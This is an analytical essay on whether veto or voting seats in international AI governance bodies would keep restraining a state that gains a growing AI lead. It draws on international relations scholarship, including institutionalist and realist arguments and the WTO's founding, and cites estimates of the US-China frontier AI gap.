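# Whether seats in international institutions keep their value when power shifts toward the states that lead in AI

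## What a seat offers a state that gives up frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 American companies build the leading ones, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and most states have no frontier developer. Many researchers expect such models to carry risks that cross borders, from engineered pandemics to loss of control over the models, and some have proposed agreements under which states would limit frontier development or leave it to others. A state that gives up something so valuable will want something in return, which could be a seat, meaning a recognised part in the decisions of the bodies that govern the technology. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether seats restrain powerful states. AI is a hard case because the state that grants the seat might later become far more powerful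 than it was when it signed.

### The bargain

Suppose a middle-sized state has good engineers, cheap electricity and a national laboratory about to train a large model. It agrees to cancel the training run, build no data centre above a certain size and admit inspectors. It makes this agreement with the leader, the state that has the most capable AI and controls its use. A follower is a state that gives up frontier development, or never had it, and is offered benefits in return.

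In return for giving up frontier AI, the leader could offer the follower money, access to models, security guarantees, or a seat in an international institution. The money could be grants, a share of AI companies' profits, or dividends from a fund that holds their stock. With access to models, the follower's hospitals, firms and ministries could use a frontier system over the internet under supervision, perhaps one that is one or two generations behind the best. Security guarantees could include a promise of defence in war, help against cyberattacks, or a promise not to build certain weapons.

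Most writing on such bargains concerns money and access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that a leading state can offer access in return for compliance with safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly ties the redistribution of gains to the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. But the leader can cut off access that runs through its servers, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems with these schemes. Money is more flexible, but it may not satisfy a state's wish to take part in AI development, as Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in a shorter account of the Dennis paper with the same title. A seat addresses that wish directly, at least formally.

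Benefit-sharing, such as giving money or supervised access, makes the follower richer or healthier but leaves the leader about as far ahead as before. Power-sharing changes the relative power of the two states. The leader shares power if it hands over offensive military technology or the weights of a frontier model (the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, which the recipient can then run unsupervised). The distinction isn't sharp, because a very large payment that the leader could never take back would also shift power over time.

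Only some seats share power. An invitation to a yearly conference takes almost nothing from the leader, but a right to stop a training run limits what the leader can do with the asset on which its advantage rests. A seat with real decision rights therefore counts as power-sharing, whatever the treaty calls it. A follower has reason to insist on such a seat, because closing a frontier programme means giving up future power as well as future income, and ordinary payments make up only for the income. However, a leader with an overwhelming advantage might be able to take the power back easily, and a follower that foresees this may refuse the deal.

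### The ladder of institutional voice

Institutional voice is a state's recognised right to take part in a body's decisions. It ranges from consultation to a veto, which differ so much that a follower offered "a seat at the table" would know very little about what it would get.

- Consultation means that others hear the follower's opinion and then decide. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which states agreed on as part of the Global Digital Compact, belongs here. Dennis and colleagues suggest it as a possible forum for talks on benefit sharing, but a state that speaks in a dialogue binds nobody.
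- A seat on a standards committee gives a say over technical rules. Imagine a committee that chooses the tests a model must pass before release. A member could press for a test of whether the model helps with pathogen design, and a failed test would delay a product, provided the leader treats the standard as binding.
- A part in writing the documents that say how a model should behave reaches further into the product. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are documents of this kind, and the companies write them. A follower with a hand in the drafting might secure a rule that the model must refuse to help attack civilian power grids. The rule would cover every copy trained on that document. It would not cover a second version that the leader trained on a different one.
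- A weighted vote gives each member a share of the decision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and recommends that a new organisation specify the conditions for safe development after a fixed period. Suppose such an organisation had 100 votes, 40 for the leader and 12 for each of five followers, and needed 70 to raise the cap. Three followers together could block an increase. One or two could not. The leader could block one alone.
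- A veto over training or deployment lets a single state say no. In its strongest form, which Finke describes from earlier proposals, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke's own analysis assumes that states lack this machinery, and then the main thing holding a great power to the agreement is the damage that a violation would do to its reputation.

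The order is rough. Twelve votes in a hundred may count for less than one well-placed sentence in a document on model behaviour.

### Formal and effective voice

A state's formal voice consists of the votes, seats and vetoes that the rules give it. Its effective voice is the difference its participation makes to what the leading AI state does.

Formal and effective voice can diverge without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a follower has a veto over the public release of new models. The leader's companies finish a model in January, use it in their own laboratories and in government, and submit it for approval in June. The follower can still block the release, so its formal voice is intact, but by then the leader has had five months of use and may have trained a successor. Companies already do something like this for commercial reasons, keeping models for internal use before release. According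 to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. A veto over training would narrow the gap between formal and effective voice, and a veto that works through hardware would narrow it further.

Voting records are a poor measure of a state's actual influence. A follower that always votes with the leader can be on the winning side every time without changing any decision. Measuring its influence requires knowing what the leader would have done if the follower had stayed away, which nobody observes directly. A state with a small formal share can also have considerable influence if it controls something the leader needs. For example, almost any AI body would listen to the Netherlands because it is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

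An entrenched seat is one that nobody can remove or reduce without its holder's consent or a very large majority. Entrenchment protects formal voice by definition, but it is disputed whether it also protects effective voice. The answer depends on how strong the leading state becomes.

### What makes an advantage decisive

A decisive AI advantage is a lead so large that the leader could break its commitments and other states could not hurt it enough to change its decision. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on everything those states could do in response, including cutting off trade, withholding chips or minerals, sabotaging data centres and going to war. If any of these would deter the leader, its advantage is not decisive. A state with a decisive advantage may still keep promises that nobody can enforce.

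An extreme case would be a leading state whose defences stop nuclear missiles and whose automated industry needs neither foreign suppliers nor foreign customers. Great wealth alone does not put a state in that position. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, but Russian nuclear weapons could still destroy American cities. A rich state may also still want to trade with poorer ones, which gives them something to withhold. Finke argues that reputation is worth more to a state with advanced AI if it still gains from trade with states that have none, but is uncertain whether those gains would last.

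A lead of some months is the time one state's models take to match what another's could do earlier, so it doesn't directly show which state could punish the other.

### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data, which run from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are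 under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation is the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

On benchmark scores, however, top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind American ones, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to an October Bloomberg Intelligence report covered in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure rests on one leaderboard, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Models that score similarly on questions and puzzles can differ widely on harder work, which matters more for a question about power. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two government institutes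 tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten.

The true American lead is probably somewhat longer than the usual seven months, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies hold theirs back for longer. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this. Even nine months is not a decisive advantage. China keeps its nuclear arsenal and its place in world trade however its models score on benchmarks, and if the present pattern holds, it will match each American capability within a year. The best current models also don't obviously confer overwhelming power. Epoch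 AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report on a trial of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

The seven-month figure is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, it measures time, so if AI progress were three times as fast, seven months would mean roughly three times the difference in capability. Second, nobody knows how large a difference would be decisive. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington a milder question, how far ahead the United States must be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

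The second reason is that the seven-month gap is measured while China is still developing frontier models and learning from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that without that learning the gap would be 13 to 14 months. If China stopped frontier development while the United States continued, the gap would grow by a month every month, reaching 31 months after two years. A cap on both states would slow this growth, but a follower that accepts a seat in exchange for stopping gives up the effort that kept it close to the leader.

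### Two views of the seat

Institutionalists hold that a seat can restrain even a state that outgrows its partners. An institution gives the leading state things it cannot easily get by force, such as access for inspectors, shared information and other states' willingness to follow common rules. The leading state risks losing these if it violates members' rights. Where seats are entrenched, it would have to break the rules to strip a member of its vote, and every state it hopes to deal with later would see it do so.

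Realists think this gets the order of causes wrong. They argue that states accept rules that suit the balance of power when they sign, and that once the balance shifts, the strongest state stops treating those rules as binding. It can then bypass an international body, meaning it gets a result despite the body's rules, by leaving the body, moving the decision elsewhere, overriding the rules informally or ignoring them. The follower keeps its seat but gradually loses its effective voice.

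At the current gap in AI between the United States and China, the two schools could agree that an American promise to China has some credibility, since China can still respond to a breach. But a follower gives up its laboratory at the start, while the benefits of its seat come over many years, through decisions it hopes to influence. Those decisions matter most to it if the leader pulls far ahead, and the schools disagree about whether the seat would lose its value at just that point.

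## The case that entrenched seats restrain a stronger leader

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) made the best-known argument that a dominant state can have good reason to limit its own power. He studied the settlements after great wars, mainly those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, because such wars can suddenly leave one state much stronger than the rest. AI might create a similar gap in power without a war.

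### The bargain after a great war

Weaker states fear that the winner of a great war will dominate them, or that it will go home and leave them to their quarrels. Ikenberry calls these dangers domination and abandonment. A follower in an AI agreement might fear that the leader will use its models to spy on the follower's ministries and dictate terms of trade. It might also fear that the leader will keep its best models at home and do nothing when criminals use an older one to shut down the follower's hospitals. Keeping the leader at a distance reduces the risk of domination but makes abandonment more likely. An institution can address both dangers because it commits the leader to take part and limits what the leader may do.

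The leader wants weaker states to cooperate willingly. It could force its position on them on almost any single question, but it would have to do so again on the next one and monitor them in between. Ikenberry, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, describes the task as turning raw power into legitimate authority. To get the weaker states to accept its authority, the leader has to calm their fears.

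The leader therefore accepts limits, giving up some of what it could take now in return for an arrangement that will serve it for longer. Ikenberry compares the result to a domestic constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". A party that wins an election can't use its victory to abolish the next one, so the losers can accept defeat. Similarly, a follower that lost a vote on a safety rule could accept the result if it knew it would still have a vote next year. The limits are only partial. After 1945 the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while keeping as much of its own freedom to act as it could.

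Ikenberry expects a larger power gap between the leading state and the others to make an institutional settlement more likely, at least at the founding. A very strong state can offer more restraint in exchange for the others' agreement, and very weak states have more reason to want that restraint. This is encouraging for followers in AI, although a leader that can offer more restraint may not be willing to.

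Ikenberry adds that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, because their politics are open enough for foreigners to see what a government plans and lobby against it. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the undemocratic states involved could not make binding commitments, as the Russian tsar's erratic personal diplomacy showed. He thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 but failed because of Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and conflicts among the allies. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. The argument therefore applies better to an AI agreement among the United States, Britain and Japan than to one between the United States and China, whichever of the two led.

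### Why the limits are hard to undo

A leading state's promise of restraint means little if that state can withdraw it the following year. Ikenberry assumes that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt (path dependence) and that an institution becomes more useful as states build more around it (increasing returns). Four mechanisms could entrench an international AI institution in this way.

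The simplest way to entrench a seat is to set a high threshold for amendments. In the earlier example of an organisation with 100 votes, the leader has 40 and each of five followers has 12. If 70 votes are enough to change the voting rules, the leader and any three followers can strip the other two of their votes. If the threshold is 89, each follower's seat is entrenched, because the other members together have only 88 votes and can't change the rules without its consent. However, no amendment threshold restrains a leader that bypasses the organisation.

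Suppose the members have spent ten years building an inspectorate, with trained staff, secure laboratories and monitoring equipment in every large data centre. The leader has a reason to stay if replacing the inspectorate would be expensive and would mean years without reliable inspections. The money already spent is a sunk cost, gone whatever the leader does, so by itself it gives the leader no reason to stay.

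The political scientist Robert Keohane built a general theory on this kind of reasoning in *After Hegemony* (1984). As Ikenberry summarises it, institutions give states information about each other, make agreements easier to reach and reduce the incentive to cheat. States still want these services after the dominant state that set up the institution has declined, so the institution can survive that decline. The worry about AI, however, is that the founder becomes stronger. Keohane's reasoning would still hold as long as the leader needed information that only willing partners could provide, for example about small training runs hidden in ordinary data centres. It would be weaker if the leader's own systems could find those runs.

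Domestic laws and agencies also make withdrawal harder. To carry out an AI treaty, the leading state's legislature might require a licence for large training runs and create an agency to issue it. Companies would then hire compliance staff and design their data centres to fit the rules. Years later, a president who wanted to leave the treaty would have to get the statute repealed despite opposition from officials whose careers depended on it and firms that didn't want to rebuild. Some of those firms would probably support withdrawal, though, because the treaty would restrict what they could train.

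Finally, a leader that removed an entrenched seat would lose legitimacy, and with it some of the other members' willing cooperation. That loss would do the leader serious harm if it depends on those members, but very little otherwise.

Ikenberry's main evidence that such ties last comes from the years after the Cold War. Many realists expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet Union was gone. The United States was then further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been in three centuries, yet its allies neither left the alliance nor armed against it. In an earlier article, *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, he had argued that realists got this wrong because they overlooked how institutions bind states. He also argues that the Soviet Union put up so little resistance to a united Germany inside NATO because its leaders thought states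 tied together in this way were less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

He admits that the Soviet threat had pushed the democracies together anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much institutions mattered before 1989. The later evidence shows that the weaker allies stayed, but it doesn't show whether the institutions changed what the United States did, which matters more to a follower.

### Binding a rising power

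The German central bank dominated monetary policy in the European Monetary System, the exchange-rate arrangement that preceded the euro. Grieco (1995), in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*, treated monetary union as a way for Germany's weaker partners to gain "voice opportunities", meaning regular chances to influence a stronger partner's policy from inside a shared institution. Grieco is a realist, so institutionalists aren't the only scholars who believe that weak states care about seats. He also notes that an effective voice is often especially important to the weaker members of military alliances.

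But weak states don't get a voice just because they want one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, objects that Grieco doesn't convincingly explain why Germany agreed to monetary union. Grieco suggests that German officials may have expected to protect price stability anyway, but in that case the union hardly constrained them. He also suggests that Germany wanted a stronger European coalition against Japan, but then Japan would be the reason for the union, and the wish to restrain Germany would explain little.

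Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's account begins with a commitment problem, in which two sides both want a deal but can't make one because one of them will later have the power and the reason to break it. In her model, a rising state and a declining state are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, the rising state wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses c whatever the outcome. The declining state therefore expects (1 − p) − c from a war and will accept any peaceful share at least that large.

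Suppose that p is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 in ten years, and that c is 0.1. Today the declining state would fight if offered less than 0.4. In ten years a war would be worth nothing to it, so the rising state could demand everything. A lasting even split would leave both better off than a war today. The rising state might sincerely promise one, but in ten years it would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state can foresee this and may attack while it still has an even chance of winning.

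An institution could prevent the war if it made the promise credible. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls this strategy institutional binding. Members set their voting weights according to today's balance of power and then leave them fixed. Everyday decisions need a weighted majority, while changes to the rules or the membership need everyone's consent. If the arrangement holds, the rising state has to behave in ten years as though p were still 0.5. She expects declining states to prefer binding to preventive war if war would bring heavy losses, if they lack reliable allies, or if an outside enemy makes it dangerous for members to fight each other.

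She applies the theory to the European Communities and to the Zollverein, the customs union that Prussia led in nineteenth-century Germany. Prussia had half of the Zollverein's population and most of its wealth but only a quarter of the votes in its legislature. A dominant state would presumably accept so few votes only in return for something, such as peaceful acceptance of its rise. She acknowledges that two cases that fit a theory don't fully test it.

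She doesn't think votes are enough. Concern for reputation may keep states honest in minor economic matters, but a state that expects to win outright may not care about losing future cooperation. The members therefore have to make defection impossible or harmful to the defector. They could put their armies under a joint command, or divide up arms production so that none could build a tank alone. They could transfer resources to offset uneven growth, or make investments that would lose most of their value if the partnership ended. An institutionalist who accepts this account should expect a vote in an AI body, without such measures, to stop restraining the leader once it is far enough ahead.

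On this account, the rising state agrees to be bound because other states can still hurt it. In AI, part of a follower's leverage is its ability to continue its own frontier programme. If it closes its laboratory before negotiating its seat, it will have less leverage in the negotiation.

### What weak states obtained in founding treaties

In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) looked for signs of such bargains in the founding treaties of international organisations created between 1945 and 2005. The more unequal the founding members were, the more likely the treaty was to contain a safeguard, either a veto or an exit clause giving members a legal right to withdraw.

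Vetoes and exit clauses seem to substitute for each other. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (2025), the same researchers' summary of their study, reports that 41 per cent of treaties that require unanimity contain an exit clause. The share is 57 per cent where each state has one vote and the majority decides, and 77 per cent where votes are weighted, usually in favour of the powerful. Unanimity already gives every member a veto, so members have less need of an exit clause.

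In an earlier draft of the study, Daßler and colleagues explain how a right to leave could protect a state that never uses it. They divide an organisation into a powerful core and a group of weak states. Membership is initially worth θ to the weak states, compared with having no organisation. Later the core can adopt policies that benefit it by x and harm the weak states by the same amount, which reduces the value of their membership to θ − x. A veto lets the weak states hold x at zero. Without a veto or an exit clause, nothing in the rules limits x. If they have only an exit clause, they will leave once x exceeds θ, so a core that wants them to stay has to keep x at or below θ.

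This would protect a follower less in an AI agreement. In the model, a state that leaves is no worse off than if the organisation had never existed. But a follower that closed its frontier laboratory when it joined can't simply reopen it, because its engineers have found other work and the leader has advanced further. If that loss is worth L, the follower will stay for any x up to θ + L. The leader could therefore exploit it more than it could exploit an ordinary member, and the extra amount would grow with the lead. The model's result also holds only if the core wants the weak to stay.

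The draft gives examples of such bargains. Eastern European states about to join the European Union demanded a right to leave, because existing members had given up many of their vetoes and could outvote the newcomers. Developing countries negotiating the International Seabed Authority feared that weighted voting would favour rich countries, and they got equal votes and an exit clause.

This evidence shows what weak states obtained when they signed, but it doesn't show that the safeguards protected them afterwards. Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses don't make withdrawal more likely, but a state can remain a member for decades without influencing anything. Treaty safeguards are also usually available to every member, including the leader. Daßler and colleagues observe that declining powers now use vetoes and exit rights to extort concessions from the organisations they founded.

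*Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider 2011) comes closer to measuring effective voice. Schneider finds that when European Union members divide gains among themselves, the results of routine bargaining depend more on political and economic leverage than on the formal rules, and weak states do badly. They can do better when the union wants to admit new members, because a state that expects to lose from enlargement can threaten to block the negotiations. A follower in an AI body should thus expect its seat to matter mainly when the leader needs its consent to something new, such as a higher cap on computing power. On ordinary business, the seat may add little to the influence the follower already has.

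### Schweller's objection and Jervis's reply

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, reviewed Ikenberry's book with some admiration but doubted that institutions can limit a dominant state. He argued that an institution controlled by strong states can bind weaker states but won't bind the strong ones, while an institution independent of strong states lacks the power to bind them. He attributed the Western alliance's survival after 1989 to the democracies' shared goals and their trust that the United States wouldn't attack them. On this view, the institutions lasted because relations were already peaceful, so their survival doesn't show that they restrained anyone.

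*Institutionalized Disagreement* continued the argument in 2002 as an exchange of letters between Schweller, Nau and Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia. Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought Schweller was looking too late in the process, because by the time leaders make that decision, years of membership may have changed what the state wants and what it can do.

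Part of this is habit, because officials keep working through the body they are used to. Institutions also gain supporters among bureaucrats, interest groups and the public. Jervis thought that both effects are weak when a government believes its vital interests are at stake, and a decisive AI advantage would surely count as a vital interest. He gave more weight to slow learning about what is desirable and feasible. In 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the chief Soviet ideologue, argued against sending troops into Poland because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position. One remark in a Politburo meeting is thin evidence, though it carries some weight because Suslov was an unlikely person to make it.

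Jervis also pointed to effects on capabilities. Britain, Germany and the United States did not use chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War, partly because their armed forces disliked these weapons and had neglected them between the wars, so the option wasn't very attractive when the time came to decide. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, and Jervis gave much of the credit to NATO, which met many of West Germany's needs for security and status.

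Schweller replied that this theory is very hard to disprove, because whenever a state breaks the rules, a defender can say that it would have broken more of them without the institution. As a test, he proposed that if Jervis is right, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even while the dominant state declines. If they depart more often, the slow effects are probably weak.

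The record since then seems to fit Schweller's view better. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024), in *The Cooptation Dilemma*, find that the United States increasingly contests the inclusive trade institutions it created and is moving towards more exclusive ones. They trace this to the original bargain, in which a dominant state gives up some control when it includes others. So the concessions that made the order acceptable to weaker states later gave the leader a reason to turn against it. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) also reconsiders his theory in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Jervis could still say that the United States would have turned away sooner without half a century of membership, which is the answer Schweller predicted.

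Jervis found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States, because its power and insularity let it resist much of the influence that institutions have on other states. An AI leader would probably be even more powerful. Henry Nau, the third correspondent, thought both sides had underrated the character of the states involved. He pointed out that Ikenberry himself traces binding institutions to large power gaps and democratic governments. If so, a follower should ask who governs the leader, and who might govern it in ten years, before it studies the voting rules.

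### A leader that expects to grow

Ikenberry's theory also assumes that the leading state expects its advantage to be temporary, and AI may overturn that assumption. In a passage that Nau quotes, Ikenberry describes the leading state after a war as "sitting on a declining power base". Such a state builds institutions because they will keep producing benefits after its power has faded. His opening chapter similarly calls victory a "windfall" and describes constitutional orders as limits on what states can do with "momentary advantages". A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a selfish reason to accept rules that will later protect it from others.

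An AI leader might instead expect its lead to grow. If its models help to build their successors, or if its rivals agree to stop, the lead could be several times larger in two years. The leader would then be better off postponing any concession until it could dictate the terms. Ikenberry asks why weak states agree to be tied to a dominant power when they could wait for its decline and get a better deal. In AI, the followers would have reason to hurry, because waiting would get them a worse deal.

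A leader still has some reasons to grant seats. A government can't be sure that its lead will grow, and a gap of about seven months could disappear if the next breakthrough happened elsewhere. A leader that takes this risk seriously might want entrenched seats in case it falls behind. As long as the leader needs something from other states, it is also easier to work with their willing cooperation than to coerce them.

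The closest historical case is the United States after 1989, which kept its alliances as its relative power rose sharply. But the institutions were already about forty years old, and the United States had accepted their limits while facing the Soviet Union. Nobody was asking it to grant a new veto at the height of its power. Schweller also doubted that institutions had restrained the United States, citing its actions in the following years, including the expansion of NATO and military action in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

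Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's theory fits AI better because it assumes that the stronger state is still rising. That state agrees to be bound because the others could act against it now, and it keeps to the bargain because it would lose too much by leaving. A follower relying on this theory would have to secure its seat early, and the seat would have to come with penalties that would still hurt a much stronger leader.

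Most of the effects that Jervis described are too slow to help, because habits and loyalties form over decades and an AI lead could widen within a few years. The effect on capabilities could be much faster. A cap on training, if inspectors can verify it, limits what the leader can do from the day it takes effect, whatever the leader later wants. A follower with a veto over raising the cap could therefore help stop the lead from becoming decisive, whereas a seat that covers only how finished models are used would come too late to do so.

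## The case that a leader goes round the seats

A veto over the training cap restrains the leader only as long as the leader accepts the cap, and realists doubt that a much stronger leader would. Mearsheimer made the best-known version of their argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), soon after the Cold War, when Western governments hoped to keep the peace in Europe by extending institutions such as NATO eastward.

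### Mearsheimer's argument

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions about states and ends with a claim about the institutions they build.

1. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements.
2. Every state has some military means of hurting others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, although they sometimes miscalculate.
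6. States therefore fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to others.
7. When they consider cooperating, they ask who will gain more and whether the other side will cheat.
8. The most powerful states create and shape institutions in order to keep or increase their share of power.
9. Institutions therefore largely mirror the distribution of power and have little influence of their own on what states do.

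Step 7 applies easily to AI. Suppose a shared laboratory for testing models would raise the leader's capabilities by 5 and a rival's by 8. Both would gain, but the leader's advantage would shrink by 3, so it might refuse to take part. Mearsheimer adds that military cheating is especially dangerous because weapons can shift the balance fast enough for the cheater to win outright. A secret training run might have the same effect.

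The move from step 8 to step 9 is less secure. Even rules that powerful states wrote to suit themselves could restrain a state that has since grown stronger, if those rules are entrenched and hard to ignore. Mearsheimer therefore needs a further premise, that the strongest state can easily change or avoid rules that no longer suit it. His main example, NATO, doesn't establish this. He describes the alliance as an American tool for managing power against the Soviet threat, and he credits the balance between the two superpowers with keeping the peace. He may be right, but during the Cold War NATO's rules and the balance of power mostly pushed its members in the same direction, so the case can't show which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

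Other scholars have done more to support the missing premise, by studying how powerful states get round rules in practice.

### Four forms of bypass

In the earlier example of the organisation with 100 votes, any three of the five followers can block a higher cap on training. If three of them do and the leader still wants to train a model above the cap, it could bypass them in four ways.

| Form of bypass | What the leader does | What becomes of the followers' votes |
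|---|---|---|
| Exit | Leaves the organisation and trains the model as a non-member | They still count, in a body that no longer covers the leader |
| Moving the decision | Agrees a higher cap with two allies in a new forum | They still count, but on lesser matters |
| Informal override | Persuades the organisation's director to classify the training run as exempt research | The question never comes to a vote |
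| Open non-compliance | Trains the model and remains a member | They block the increase, and the leader ignores the result |

A leader that leaves an organisation loses its vote and whatever the organisation provides, such as inspection reports from rivals' data centres. To move a decision to another forum, it needs partners who will meet there. If it stays and openly breaks the rules, it keeps the benefits of membership as long as other members tolerate this, but everyone can see the breach and some may retaliate. The leader often gives up least by overriding a decision informally, which may leave no trace in the voting record.

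The United States has gone round international institutions by withdrawing from them, negotiating elsewhere and sidelining them. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, lists the Trump administration's withdrawals from UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes how trade negotiations moved from the World Trade Organization (WTO) to bilateral and regional treaties as countries with good alternatives looked for more leverage. Stone also writes that the United States marginalised the UN Security Council when the council did not support its policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

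A seat can lose value in this way even if the body that grants it does not change. The G-7 was a club of rich countries whose talks steered much of the world economy. Italy and Canada were its marginal members, and Stone notes that their closest rivals envied their seats. During George W. Bush's second term, the United States began to work through the larger G-20 instead. Italy and Canada kept their seats in the G-7, but much of its business had moved to the G-20.

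Some cases don't fit a single row of the table. Goldstein and Sykes describe American policy under Trump as an "informal exit" from the WTO, because the United States remained a member but disregarded the rules.

### How two powers left the old GATT

The clearest case of exit is the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO). From 1947 the main trade treaty was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under its most-favoured-nation rule, a member that cut a tariff for one country had to cut it for every member. Each member had one vote, although in practice members decided by consensus. Amending the most-favoured-nation rule required every member's acceptance, so developing states had an entrenched seat, at least on the rule that mattered most to them.

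In the 1970s the rich members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) put new rules on subsidies and other subjects into separate codes, which most developing states didn't sign. In the next round of talks, from 1986 to 1994, the United States and the European Community wanted all members to accept new obligations, including protection for patents and copyrights. Brazil and India led the resistance. They could have blocked an amendment to GATT, so the two powers didn't rely on one.

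Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2003) gives the standard account, in which the United States and the European Community put nearly all the new trade agreements into a single package that a state had to accept whole to join the WTO. They then joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their GATT obligations to any state that stayed outside the WTO. A developing country could refuse the package and keep all its rights under the old treaty, but those rights no longer guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. Pauwelyn's *The Transformation of World Trade* (2005) reports that by 2005 all but two of the WTO's more than thirty agreements bound all 148 members.

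Steinberg distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which states rely on the procedural rules, from power-based bargaining, in which they also use outside advantages such as the size of their markets. When bargaining is law-based, consensus produces roughly even results that leave every state at least as well off as before. When it is power-based, consensus can produce lopsided results, and some members may end up worse off even though nobody formally objected. He finds that members launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and concluded them through power-based bargaining. If an AI body worked the same way, a follower could help decide whether to open talks on a new cap but have little say over the cap itself.

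The episode supports the realists, but developing countries did win concessions, including a promise to phase out quotas on their textiles. The new organisation also kept equal votes and consensus, which Steinberg explains by arguing that consensus helps powerful states learn what the others will accept. The manoeuvre also required two powers to act together. If the United States had acted alone, the European market would have remained open to states that refused its terms. A follower facing a single AI leader would have a similar alternative if a second state could supply comparable models.

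### Go-it-alone power

The developing states joined the WTO voluntarily, which usually suggests that a state expects to gain. Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why that inference can be wrong. Some states have what he calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to set up a new arrangement and benefit from it whether or not others take part. Doing so removes the old situation as an option, so the others must choose between joining and staying outside. They may join even though they would have preferred that nothing had changed.

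Suppose a follower's membership of an AI body is worth 10 to it, mainly because the body gives it a veto and access to good models. The leader and two allies then set up a new group, share their best models only with its members and let the leader set the rules. Membership of the new group is worth 6 to the follower, while membership of the old body, without the leader, is now worth 4. The follower joins the new group and gains 2, but it is still 4 worse off than before the group existed.

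The leader doesn't have to threaten anyone. A threat to leave is credible only if the leader is willing to leave, but in Gruber's cases the winners would go ahead whether or not others joined. His two main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Once the United States and Canada had agreed to trade freely with each other, Mexico could no longer keep all three countries trading on the old terms.

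Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, makes a related point about politics within countries. He argues that political scientists tend to treat institutions as cooperation for mutual benefit because they look only at the people who made the agreement. Members of a legislative coalition may cooperate with each other and use their majority to impose an agency on everyone else. The losers in domestic politics usually can't leave, but states can refuse to join an international body, so Gruber has to explain why they so often join.

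Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credited Gruber with insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. Go-it-alone power is also limited, because the leader must gain from the new arrangement without the state that objects. The leader has little of this power over a follower whose factories make parts that the leader's data centres can't do without.

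### Stone's theory of informal governance

Exit is drastic, and a leader may not need it if it can get its way from inside. Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, has done the most to explain how. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) summarises the theory in his book and separates three kinds of power. Formal power is essentially a state's official voice in the institution. Informal power is the ability to get results by going outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of an organisation, though this has drawbacks. Structural power comes from an attractive outside option, meaning something worthwhile that a state can achieve without the institution, when using that option would also harm the other members.

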